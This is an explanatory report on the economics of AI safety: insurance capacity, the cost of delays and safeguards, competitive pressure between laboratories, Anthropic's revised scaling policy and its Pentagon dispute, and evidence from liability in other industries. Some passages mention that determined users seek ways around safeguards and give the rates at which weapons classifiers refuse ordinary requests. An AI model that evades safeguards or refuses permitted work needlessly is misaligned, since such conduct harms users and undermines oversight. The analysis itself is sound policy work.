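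The specialist policies also have low limits. CSIS puts the largest at $25 million to $50 million per customer. A wealthy company facing a $100 million loss would still bear half of it under a $50 million policy with a flat premium, so it would still spend $2.47 million on extra safety.

### What the leading developers hold

OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in October 2025, arranged through the broker Aon. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) noted that the *Financial Times*, which reported the figure, also found sources who disputed it. Even $300 million is about 2% of OpenAI's revenue that year. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion settlement with authors.

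Moral hazard is a minor problem at the largest laboratories because they would pay for most of a billion-dollar failure themselves. For the same reason, their insurers have little influence over them. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so the threat of losing a policy worth a few hundred million dollars would hardly determine when it releases a model.

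Insurance Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI has also considered setting up a captive, an insurance company that a firm owns and uses to insure itself. A captive makes the firm set money aside for claims, but it is a poor regulator because its managers answer to the firm it insures.

### Harm too large to insure

Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. In it, the company warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), and that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Companies fill prospectuses with warnings partly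 to protect themselves from shareholder suits, so these are weak evidence of how likely such an incident is. But the figures on reinsurance support the warning about capacity. The world's reinsurers, which insure insurers, had a little over $700 billion of capital in 2025, and they also need it for hurricanes and earthquakes. All of it would cover less than a sixth of the $5 trillion cyberattack in Baker's example.

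Insurers also worry about many smaller losses happening together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million through its AI system. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects about ten a year, costing $100 million in total, and a year with more than 20 would come less than once in 500 years. If all the businesses rent the same model and one fault hits them all, the insurer faces a 1% chance a year of losing $10 billion. The average loss is the same, but the insurer needs $10 billion in reserve instead of about $200 million.

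An uninsured developer pays no premium that rises with the danger and faces no inspection by an insurer. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* also points out that a developer has no financial reason to care about harm beyond the value of its assets and any insurance.

Buying some insurance would do little to change this. In Baker's example, where the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the developer bears only $40 million of the $500 million expected loss. If it bought $100 billion of cover at a fair price, it would pay a $10 million premium, which would raise its share to $50 million.

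### Compulsory cover, pooled funds and a state backstop

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. This would help most with firms that are too poor to pay for the harm they do, if insurers price the risk. Suppose the company in the running example has only about $25 million and faces strict liability. Without insurance, it spends $1.16 million on extra safety. If the law makes it buy $100 million of cover and the premium fully reflects its precautions, it spends $4.32 million. But if the premium is flat, it spends nothing on extra safety, so the mandate would compensate victims while making accidents more common. Before requiring insurance, lawmakers would therefore want some evidence that insurers can tell safe developers from unsafe ones.

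Trout is optimistic about this, even for disasters. He notes that nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated one serious incident for every 400 years of running a reactor, which turned out to be roughly right, unlike a government report's figure of one in 20,000. But those insurers could inspect a fairly small number of similar plants. It is harder to price the risk of an AI model that can copy itself or that thousands of strangers have downloaded.

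A mandate also fails if nobody will sell the insurance. Trout would prefer the labs to form a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its customers, with premiums based on each member's risk. The members would understand one another's technology better than an outside insurer would, and each would have money at stake in the others' safety. If they refused, the government could require insurers to offer cover through a joint pool. American nuclear operators use both arrangements.

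A mutual insurer would be a weak source of money because there are few leading laboratories. If five laboratories contributed $10 billion each, they could pay for 1% of a $5 trillion disaster. A mutual would be more useful for inspections, but rivals may not want to show each other their unreleased models, and members that are all in a hurry might agree on lax rules.

Only a government could promise to pay trillions of dollars. CSIS suggests that Congress prepare a backstop in which private insurers pay the first layer of losses from a catastrophe and the government pays for losses above that. Two models are the Price-Anderson Act and the federal programme that has supported terrorism insurance since 2002.

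A free state backstop could greatly weaken the incentive. Suppose private insurers cover the first $10 billion of Baker's cyberattack, and the state pays the rest and shields the developer from further claims. The developer's expected cost falls from $40 million to a premium of about $1 million. The terrorism programme also charges insurers nothing in advance for its share, but this does little damage because the owner of an office block can't do much about terrorism, whereas a developer can do a great deal about what its model can do.

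To restore the incentive, the state would have to charge about $499 million a year for its layer of insurance and cut the fee when the developer became safer. Officials would need to estimate the probability of a loss that private insurers are unwilling to price. They could instead offer the state insurance only to developers that pass specified tests, which would amount to regulation for any developer that wanted the protection. CSIS proposes licensing independent organisations to do such checking.

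## What extra safety costs in delay and lost sales

Damages, lost customers and insurance premiums determine how much a firm can save by preventing a failure. Whether prevention is profitable also depends on what it costs. Extra safety work takes staff and computing power and can delay a release. Safeguards also block some harmless requests, and a careful firm may turn away customers whose plans it considers dangerous.

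### Staff, computing power and refusals

Testing a model for two more weeks would cost about $12 million if it took $10 million of computing power and fifty researchers who each cost their employer $1 million a year. That is small for a leading laboratory. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, or about $183 million a day.

A safeguard that runs all the time can cost much more than a test. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to block help with dangerous weapons. The filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. If a model brought in $5 billion a year at a 50% margin, and all $2.5 billion of its costs went on running it, the filters would add nearly $600 million a year. The refusals would lose about $19 million of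 revenue a year if every request were worth the same, and more if frustrated customers left.

These costs can fall quickly. In January 2026 Anthropic described a newer version that needed about 1% more computing and refused 0.05% of requests. On the same assumptions, it would cost $25 million in computing and $2.5 million in lost revenue. A firm that would reject the first version as too expensive might well adopt the second without any change in the law.

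### What a two-week delay costs

Now suppose the firm holds the same model back for two weeks. It gives up the profit it would have made in that time:

$5 billion × 50% × 2/52 ≈ $96 million

If the delay lowers the chance of a failure by one percentage point, it saves the firm 1% of what the failure would cost it. The delay therefore pays only if the failure would cost at least $9.6 billion. In general, the break-even cost of a failure is the cost of the delay divided by the reduction in the chance of failure.

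| Change to the example | Cost of the delay | Failure cost at which the delay pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | $96m | $9.6bn |
| The chance of failure falls by 5 points | $96m | $1.9bn |
| The chance of failure falls by 0.1 points | $96m | $96bn |
| The delay lasts four weeks, for the same 1 point | $192m | $19bn |
| Customers make half the missed purchases later | $48m | $4.8bn |
| A year's sales all arrive two weeks late, and money earns 10% a year | $9.6m | $0.96bn |
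| Rivals also take 4% of the model's sales for a year | $196m | $20bn |

A loss the size of Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors would not justify the two-week delay in the first row. A 1% fall in the market value of a $1 trillion company might, because it would be a $10 billion loss. If the firm bears only a tenth of the damage from a failure, the failure would have to do $96 billion of damage to justify the delay.

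Whether the firm recovers the sales depends largely on when it releases the next model. If the next model comes out on its planned date, the delayed model has two weeks less to sell and the firm loses the money. If the next model is also delayed by two weeks, the firm still earns most of the profit, but later, provided customers wait.

Delay costs more when a firm is growing fast. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in three months, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing for the company. If that growth had come two weeks later, revenue for the quarter would have been about $0.9 billion lower. At a 50% margin, the lost profit would be roughly $470 million. If the delay reduced the probability of a loss by one percentage point, that loss would have to be at least $47 billion for the delay to break even. These estimates are probably too high for a single late release, because models already on sale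 would have produced some of the growth.

Safety work is easier to justify financially when it doesn't delay the release. If the fifty researchers can run their tests while the model is still in training, the firm pays only the $12 million, and the tests pay for themselves if they reduce the risk of a $1.2 billion failure by one percentage point. Some tests need the finished model, though, and a firm that finds a serious fault will have to delay anyway.

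### Why each firm may wait for the others

Part of the cost of a delay depends on what rivals do. For example, two laboratories might each have a new model that they could release now or test for two more weeks. A failure at either would cost each of them $3 billion, because regulators and customers would become wary of the whole industry. Two weeks of testing lowers a laboratory's chance of causing such a failure by one percentage point, which reduces each laboratory's expected losses by $30 million.

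If both laboratories wait, each loses about $10 million from late sales. If one waits alone, it loses $96 million, of which its rival gains $50 million. The table shows the result for one laboratory, compared with neither waiting.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory waits | +$50m | −$66m |
| Laboratory releases now | +$80m | $0 |

Each laboratory does better by releasing now, whatever the other does. So both release now, although each would be $50 million better off if both waited.

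Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield analysed this problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three worked with OpenAI. They argued that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety, and identified five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- A firm trusts that the others will cooperate.
- It gains more when everyone cooperates.
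- It loses less if it cooperates and the others do not.
- It gains less by exploiting the others' cooperation.
- It suffers more if nobody cooperates.

In the example, trust alone changes nothing, because a laboratory that is certain its rival will wait still earns $80 million by releasing and only $50 million by waiting. Trust can matter if long contracts keep most customers where they are, so that a laboratory waiting alone loses $40 million of sales and its rival gains only $10 million. Waiting alone then costs $10 million after counting the lower risk, and releasing while the rival waits earns $40 million, which is less than the $50 million from waiting too. A laboratory should therefore wait if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

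The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* warns that competition can push developers to spend less on testing and safeguards in order to release sooner. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. These statements are weaker evidence than they appear, because a company that does not want to slow down has good reason to say it can't. Several companies also added safeguards in 2025, which shows that competition does not always prevent investment in safety.

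Investors could add to the pressure. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that once Anthropic goes public, analysts may call it slow and too safe if OpenAI releases a stronger model first. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) says this could lead some investors to pay less for the shares. Investors would have little power to change the company's policy, since a company controlled by the founders will have 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). But a lower share price would make it more expensive to raise money and pay staff in shares.

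All this arguably exaggerates the conflict between safety and profit. Business customers pay for reliability, and the two weeks of testing might make the model more reliable as well as less dangerous. If testing raised the model's sales by 4% for a year, the extra $100 million of profit would cover the cost of the delay even if a disaster was never likely. This argument applies mainly to faults that harm the customers themselves.

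Firms also have reason to fear an accident that damages the whole industry, and the $3 billion loss in the example reflects this. But waiting does not protect a laboratory from its rival's accident, and half the benefit of its caution goes to the rival. Fear of a shared disaster is therefore a better reason to want a rule for everyone than to be careful alone. It makes waiting alone worthwhile only if the laboratory's own loss would reach the same $9.6 billion.

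### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The company withdrew that unilateral promise on 24 February 2026.

The new text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives a "collective action problem" as the reason. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, it argues, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument repeats the conclusion of the two-laboratory example and adds that a careful firm's withdrawal would make the world less safe. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*,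 the company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic did not claim that a pause had already cost it money, and its policy says the situation the company fears "has not yet arisen". In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had introduced the safeguards for its existing danger level, including the weapons filters, at "reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It expected the safeguards for the next levels to become unaffordable or impossible. It cited a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

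The episode is therefore evidence of what managers expected safety to cost. The experience Anthropic described was rather encouraging, but the expectation still matters because the potential cost of a promise to pause has no upper limit. In the delay example, a year's pause would cost the firm $2.5 billion in profit even if every customer came back.

In place of the old promise, the policy has three commitments that depend on competitors:

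1. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
2. If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches their safety.
3. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

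Under the first commitment, Anthropic loses few sales by waiting because no rival is close enough to take the customers. The second is the kind of conditional cooperation that Askell and colleagues hoped for. Its weakness is that it depends on "every" competitor, so one careless competitor releases Anthropic from it. Poor information also releases Anthropic, and the company admits that it will often not know enough to tell whether a commitment applies.

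The change may also have damaged trust. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the policy closely thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded laboratories' safety commitments were worthless. If rivals concluded the same, they would be less willing to wait for Anthropic in future.

### Anthropic's refusal of military uses

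Three days later, Anthropic lost business over a different limit. It had refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and told all federal agencies to stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military work, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

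The cancelled contract was worth $200 million, as Minevich (2026), in *Anthropic just sued the Pentagon*, reported. Anthropic's executives gave much larger figures when the company sued in March. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* collected their statements to the courts:

| Business affected | Sum | Had it happened? |
|---|---|---|
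| One financial technology customer's contract | Cut from $10m to $5m | Yes |
| Another contract | $15m | Paused |
| A partner's switch to a rival model for a government project | Over $100m of expected revenue | The switch had; the revenue was a forecast |
| Negotiations with financial institutions | About $180m in total | Disrupted, not lost |
| Existing and expected Defense Department contracts | Over $150m a year | Expected immediately |
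| All revenue in 2026 | "multiple billions of dollars" | Forecast |

The refusal cost Anthropic money, but nearly all the large sums are forecasts the company made while trying to persuade judges that it was suffering serious harm. The forecasts also assumed that the government's measures would stay in force, but the California court blocked their enforcement while the case continued (US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order*). By the third quarter, the $150 million a year from defence contracts was less than Anthropic's revenue for a single day. The company had also gained many consumers who approved of its stand.

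The courts have since disagreed about whether the government could impose these costs. In August the California judge found that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley (2026), *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The government's appeal was still open in October (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter (2026), *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different rule. The Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still pending in November (Krumins and Ligon (2026), *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of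 War*).

The appeals court's reasoning could cause other suppliers to lose more sales because of their safeguards. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might "manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing tasks that the department considered authorised. On this view, a developer's power to make its model refuse a request, which is a safeguard for most customers, can be a reason for a defence customer not to buy.

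Most of the forecast loss came from the government's attempt to drive away Anthropic's other customers, not from the contract Anthropic turned down. An ordinary customer who dislikes a supplier's limits can only take its own business elsewhere. Nolan reported that Anthropic's prospectus still warns that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

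### Proposals for limits that bind every laboratory

If a laboratory loses customers by waiting alone, one remedy is to make all laboratories wait together. A few weeks before Anthropic filed for its share sale, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing the most advanced models, according to PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other laboratories don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

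OpenAI made a more specific proposal in November. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to agree on a limit that none will cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone, and then to set the next limit (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, supported agreed limits. They wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). This is a direct statement from a laboratory's leaders that caution put it at a disadvantage, though they were also arguing that rivals should accept the same disadvantage.

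Pachocki would base the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of a text, so a lower score is better. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which was about 0.99 for its models at the time of GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when they began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

Laboratories can't compare these scores directly because, as Davidmanheim points out, Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens (fragments of text) than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 1,000. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, they score 1.00 and 0.77 per token. The second model is no better than the first, even though its score makes it appear close to solving open problems in mathematics.

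Anthropic's Jared Kaplan raised two further difficulties on 4 December. Each laboratory measures perplexity on its own private code, so the scales would differ even if the tokens matched. The score also covers only the first stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same score, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. That gap comes from later training, mainly reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. A limit on the first stage would push laboratories to do more of this later training, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

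Even a good measure would need someone to enforce it. In the two-laboratory example, a laboratory gains $30 million by breaking the agreement while its rival keeps it. A penalty above $30 million is enough if each laboratory expects the other to comply. If a laboratory expects its rival to cheat, the penalty has to exceed $66 million, the loss from being the only one to wait. Neither penalty works if nobody can detect the breach. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essays name no outside verifier, whereas Kaplan's post proposes evaluators who work inside the laboratories.

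A private agreement between laboratories to slow down might also face an antitrust challenge, since competition law generally forbids rivals from restricting supply together. The agreement would have to include every laboratory close to the frontier, which is harder than slowing any one of them, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*. A laboratory that stays out can take customers from all the others while they wait, so staying out becomes more profitable as more laboratories join. Governments could remove that advantage by imposing the limit on every laboratory, and could also protect the laboratories from antitrust claims.

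## Whether liability and bad publicity made other industries safer

In theory, a firm that expects lawsuits or bad publicity should spend more on preventing failures. This is hard to test in AI because the whole industry has faced much the same lawsuits and headlines at the same time, leaving no similar firms for comparison. The evidence is better in other industries, where a new law or scandal has occasionally put pressure on some firms but not others. Economists have used these "natural experiments" to estimate the pressure's effect.

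Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Researchers measure the change among the affected firms, then subtract the change among similar firms that were not affected. The second change is an estimate of what would have happened anyway. If something else affected only one of the groups at the same time, the result will include changes that liability or bad publicity did not cause.

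### What happened when states capped malpractice damages

Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped what injured patients could recover for pain, suffering and other harm that has no market price. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that avoidable hospital injuries became more common after the caps. It compared the five states with 26 that introduced no cap, using 22 indicators of avoidable harm. Injuries rose by about 16%, while malpractice payouts per doctor fell by 31%, according to *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (Needleman, 2022).

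An effect of that size is plausible. In the running example, cutting the share of harm the AI company pays for by 31% would raise its remaining chance of failure by about 20%.

The result is still surprising, because malpractice law should have given doctors little financial reason to be careful. Nora Freeman Engstrom, who reviewed an earlier version of the study for the online law journal Jotwell in 2015, pointed out that only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue. Most doctors are also insured, and a claim does not usually raise a doctor's premium.

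The study's main weakness is that only five states changed their law, all within about two years. Zabinski and Black concede that some other change in those states' health care could explain the rise. Their indicators come from hospital billing records, which miss many injuries. They also found no clear increase in deaths.

*Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* is less encouraging about liability, concluding that malpractice law plays "at most a modest role" in improving care. Needleman describes a 2020 review of 37 studies, most of which found no statistically significant link between the risk of being sued and better care. He replies that many of the studies were too small to detect a link, and that nearly all the estimates for legal reforms pointed towards worse care when liability fell. He was arguing for a higher damages cap in California, but his statistical point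 is sound.

Evidence from car insurance is just as divided. Under no-fault insurance, careless drivers have less reason to fear a lawsuit. Engstrom notes that some researchers found more road deaths after New Zealand and Quebec adopted it, while others found no effect in American states.

### When suppliers withdraw

In 1990 Vitek, the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt because of the many lawsuits over implants that broke up inside patients. The patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Each joint contained about five cents' worth, and DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars from the business. It won every case that went to trial, but the litigation lasted ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

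DuPont could not have recovered that by raising its price. If it had sold $3,000 worth of polymer, it would have needed to charge about 13,000 times as much. Instead it stopped supplying makers of permanent implants, and other large suppliers did the same. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Companies that made heart valves and pacemakers also lost their supply of materials, although nobody had complained about their products.

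Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, estimated the effect from 46,645 medical device patents. They excluded jaw and breast implants, the products at the centre of the lawsuits, to separate the effect of the materials shortage from that of the product failures. If patenting in the other implant categories had trailed the rest of the medical device industry by its usual margin after 1990, they would have averaged 1.54 new patents per category per year. They averaged 0.98, which is 36% fewer.

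American firms' implant patents fell even relative to those of foreign firms, which sold to the same worried patients but had easier access to materials. This suggests that patients' fear of implants, which could also have discouraged inventors, doesn't explain the whole decline. A more serious limitation is that patents don't measure injuries, and some of the implants that nobody developed might have been dangerous. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost $4.1 billion a year or more, but they don't subtract the value of any injuries that patients avoided.

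Lawsuits also discourage companies that make the finished product from launching new ones. Galasso and Luo, in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that after lawsuits over a medical device, both the defendants and other firms in the same device category became less likely to launch new products. Their patenting did not slow, so they seem to have kept inventing but brought fewer products to market.

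In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers of implant materials from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implant. Patenting recovered gradually, four to five years later.

Galasso and Luo suggest that AI could see similar withdrawals, because large suppliers sell a general-purpose input to many small firms that a lawsuit could bankrupt. After a few suits over medical advice, an AI laboratory might stop selling health start-ups access to its model instead of making it safer for patients. That would be a good result only if the start-ups' products did more harm than good. But an exemption like the one Congress gave polymer makers would be harder to justify for a laboratory, because it can retrain its model, while DuPont could not redesign a jaw joint.

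### What publicity achieved

In October 2009 the public learned that a Los Angeles hospital had set a scanner wrongly and given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans. The *New York Times* published more than 20 articles on the dangers of medical radiation over the next two years, and inventors began working on the problem.

*Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared patents in eight categories concerned with limiting or controlling radiation with patents in 132 other categories covering the same kinds of machine. From 2010, the eight categories averaged about 3.4 patents a year each, roughly 110% more than the 1.6 expected from the other categories. Comparisons with more distant technologies, such as MRI scanners or medical implants, gave increases of between 36% and 87%. Hospitals ordered fewer high-radiation scans but replaced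 their scanners sooner, which suggests that they were willing to pay for safer machines.

Eight categories is a small number, and a patent for a safety feature does not show that any patient received a lower dose. Publicity may not be the only cause, since the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also asked manufacturers for improvements and took longer to approve their devices. The study provides little evidence about lawsuits, because liability law did not change. Its findings do fit Karpoff's rule that a firm suffers when it harms the people it trades with.

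A study of American mines measured injuries directly. A disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. Congress then required mining companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to report their safety violations in their financial filings. The government had been publishing the same records on a little-visited website since 2000, so the new rule changed only how many people saw them.

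*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not have to file. Violations per hour of inspection fell by 11% and injuries by 13%. But coal miners produced less per hour as safety improved, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue. Some of the pressure to improve safety seems to have come from investors. When a company reported that inspectors had found an imminent danger, its shares fell by an average of 0.41%, and mutual funds reduced their holdings.

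Christensen and colleagues tested whether the later gap came from public anger falling mainly on large, well-known companies after the disaster, rather than from the filings. They looked at how the two groups reacted to an earlier law, which followed fatal accidents in 2006 and applied to every mine. Both reacted in the same way, which makes the filings a more convincing explanation.

### Two cases where the safety gain is doubtful

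Publicity can change how customers behave without any clear gain in safety. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in their windows. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose by about 5%, and that a restaurant earned 5% more with an A than with a B. Inspectors might have become more generous, so they also compared hospital admissions for food-borne illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California, and found a 20% fall.

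Many officials cited that figure when they introduced grades elsewhere, but later evidence casts doubt on it. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the grades were introduced. Illness fell across the region as the outbreak faded. When they applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, they found almost the same effect.

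In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) showed that illness in Los Angeles fell relative to central and northern California, but not significantly relative to the rest of southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rules might have influenced neighbouring counties. The outbreak seems a more likely explanation, because theirs would require the grades to have reduced illness about as much in counties that did not use them as in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, so those findings still give reason to think that diners responded to the grades.

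Laws that make companies tell people about data breaches have a similar record. California passed the first in 2002, and every state had one by 2018. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission to compare states that adopted the laws at different times, and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6%. An earlier version of the study found no statistically significant effect, according to iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?*.

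Even a real fall of 6% would not show that companies had become more careful, because people warned of a breach can prevent some theft themselves by watching their bank accounts more closely. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* found that firms were more likely to increase cybersecurity spending after the laws. But *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* found no decrease in the number or size of breaches. Both findings could be right if companies spent the money on measures that looked good but stopped few attacks.

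Customers may have given companies little reason to improve. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) found no evidence that a large American retailer lost revenue after disclosing a major breach.

### Is product liability worth its cost?

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that liability adds little safety for many widely sold products, because regulators already set standards for them and customers who hear about accidents buy something else. They cited research on small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine that found no clear safety benefit from greater liability. They also argued that lawsuits are expensive, and thought it reasonable to assume that each dollar a victim receives involves about another dollar of legal and administrative costs.

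Their argument depends on how much pressure a firm already faces, as the running example shows. If nothing else makes the AI company careful, strict liability cuts the combined yearly cost of safety work and accidents from $20 million to $10.65 million, a gain of $9.35 million. If legal costs equal the $6.3 million that victims receive, they would use up about two thirds of that gain. If regulators and customers already make the company spend $2.47 million on safety, adding liability saves only another $0.77 million, but the legal costs are still $6.3 million.

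John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that a few studies could not support such a broad conclusion, and that lawsuits fill gaps left by regulation and markets. They also objected to judging the law only by its costs and its effect on accidents, because in their view it exists partly to let injured people hold those who wronged them to account.

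The hospital study supports Goldberg and Zipursky, although it concerns a service, not a product. Hospitals are heavily regulated and doctors have professional reasons to take care, yet injuries apparently rose when the threat of damages fell. DuPont's experience strongly supports Polinsky and Shavell on legal costs, since the company spent $40 million on cases it did not lose at trial.

The evidence on whether customers push firms to be safer is mixed. Makers of scanners developed safer technology without a change in liability law, much as Polinsky and Shavell would expect. But their customers were hospitals, which employ people who understand scanners. Restaurant customers couldn't inspect the kitchen, and Jin and Leslie found that revenue did not respond to hygiene scores before the grades appeared. Restaurant chains were a partial exception. Jin and Leslie explain in the magazine Choices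 that even then chains had better hygiene than other restaurants, because they had a reputation to protect.

None of these studies can settle whether injured people deserve a way to hold firms to account, because that is a question about justice. On safety alone, Polinsky and Shavell's objection seems fairly weak for AI now, because no American state requires a laboratory to run a particular test before releasing a model, and customers can't see how thoroughly the laboratory has tested it. The objection would be stronger if legislators required demanding tests or trustworthy auditors told buyers which models were safe.

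### When pressure is likely to work on AI firms

Liability and bad publicity seem most likely to improve safety when outsiders can observe failures, victims can identify the firm responsible, the firm knows how to fix the problem, and it has enough money to pay. No study has tested these conditions separately, so they are only a reasonable reading of a few cases.

Mine inspectors recorded dangerous conditions whether or not the owner wanted them to, so the filings spread reliable information. Unlike a hospital patient, who knows who treated her, a victim of identity theft may never learn which company lost her data. Scanner makers could add dose alerts fairly easily, but DuPont had no comparable way to make jaw joints safe, and its surest protection was to leave the market. Plaintiffs also targeted DuPont because Vitek could no longer pay.

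| Condition | Ordinary chatbot error | Harm to a vulnerable user | Catastrophe through misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can observe the failure | Usually, if the user can check the answer | Partly; conversations are private and lawyers dispute the cause | They will see the damage, but perhaps not the model's part in it |
| Victims can identify the firm | Yes | Yes, if they or their families find the conversations | Often not |
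| The firm knows a remedy | Often | Partly | Partly |
| The firm can pay | Usually | A large firm can; a small one may not | No |

Ordinary chatbot errors come closest to meeting all the conditions. A business that rents a model can record its mistakes, complain to the laboratory and try a competitor. It can also restrict the chatbot to approved answers or send difficult questions to an employee. The main obstacle is that many losses are too small to justify a lawsuit, so complaints and lost contracts will probably do more than courts to improve safety.

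When a vulnerable user is harmed, the records can be unusually good, because the chatbot stores the conversation that the family needs as evidence. A company can also add age checks and interrupt conversations about suicide, though it may not know how many deaths these measures would prevent. If it doubts that they will work, it can exclude teenagers. That would resemble DuPont's withdrawal, but it might be the right decision if the company cannot make a companion chatbot safe for children. Character.AI's bankruptcy shows how quickly the last condition can fail.

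A catastrophe caused by misuse fits the conditions least well, because investigators may never discover which model the criminals used, and determined users keep looking for ways around a lab's safeguards.

Waiting for bad publicity to prompt improvements is also much more dangerous in AI than in mining. Christensen and colleagues describe a long pattern of Congress tightening mine safety law after fatal accidents, including a fire that killed 91 people and two accidents that killed 14. An industry can improve this way, but only after many deaths, and the first AI catastrophe could be far larger than any of these accidents.

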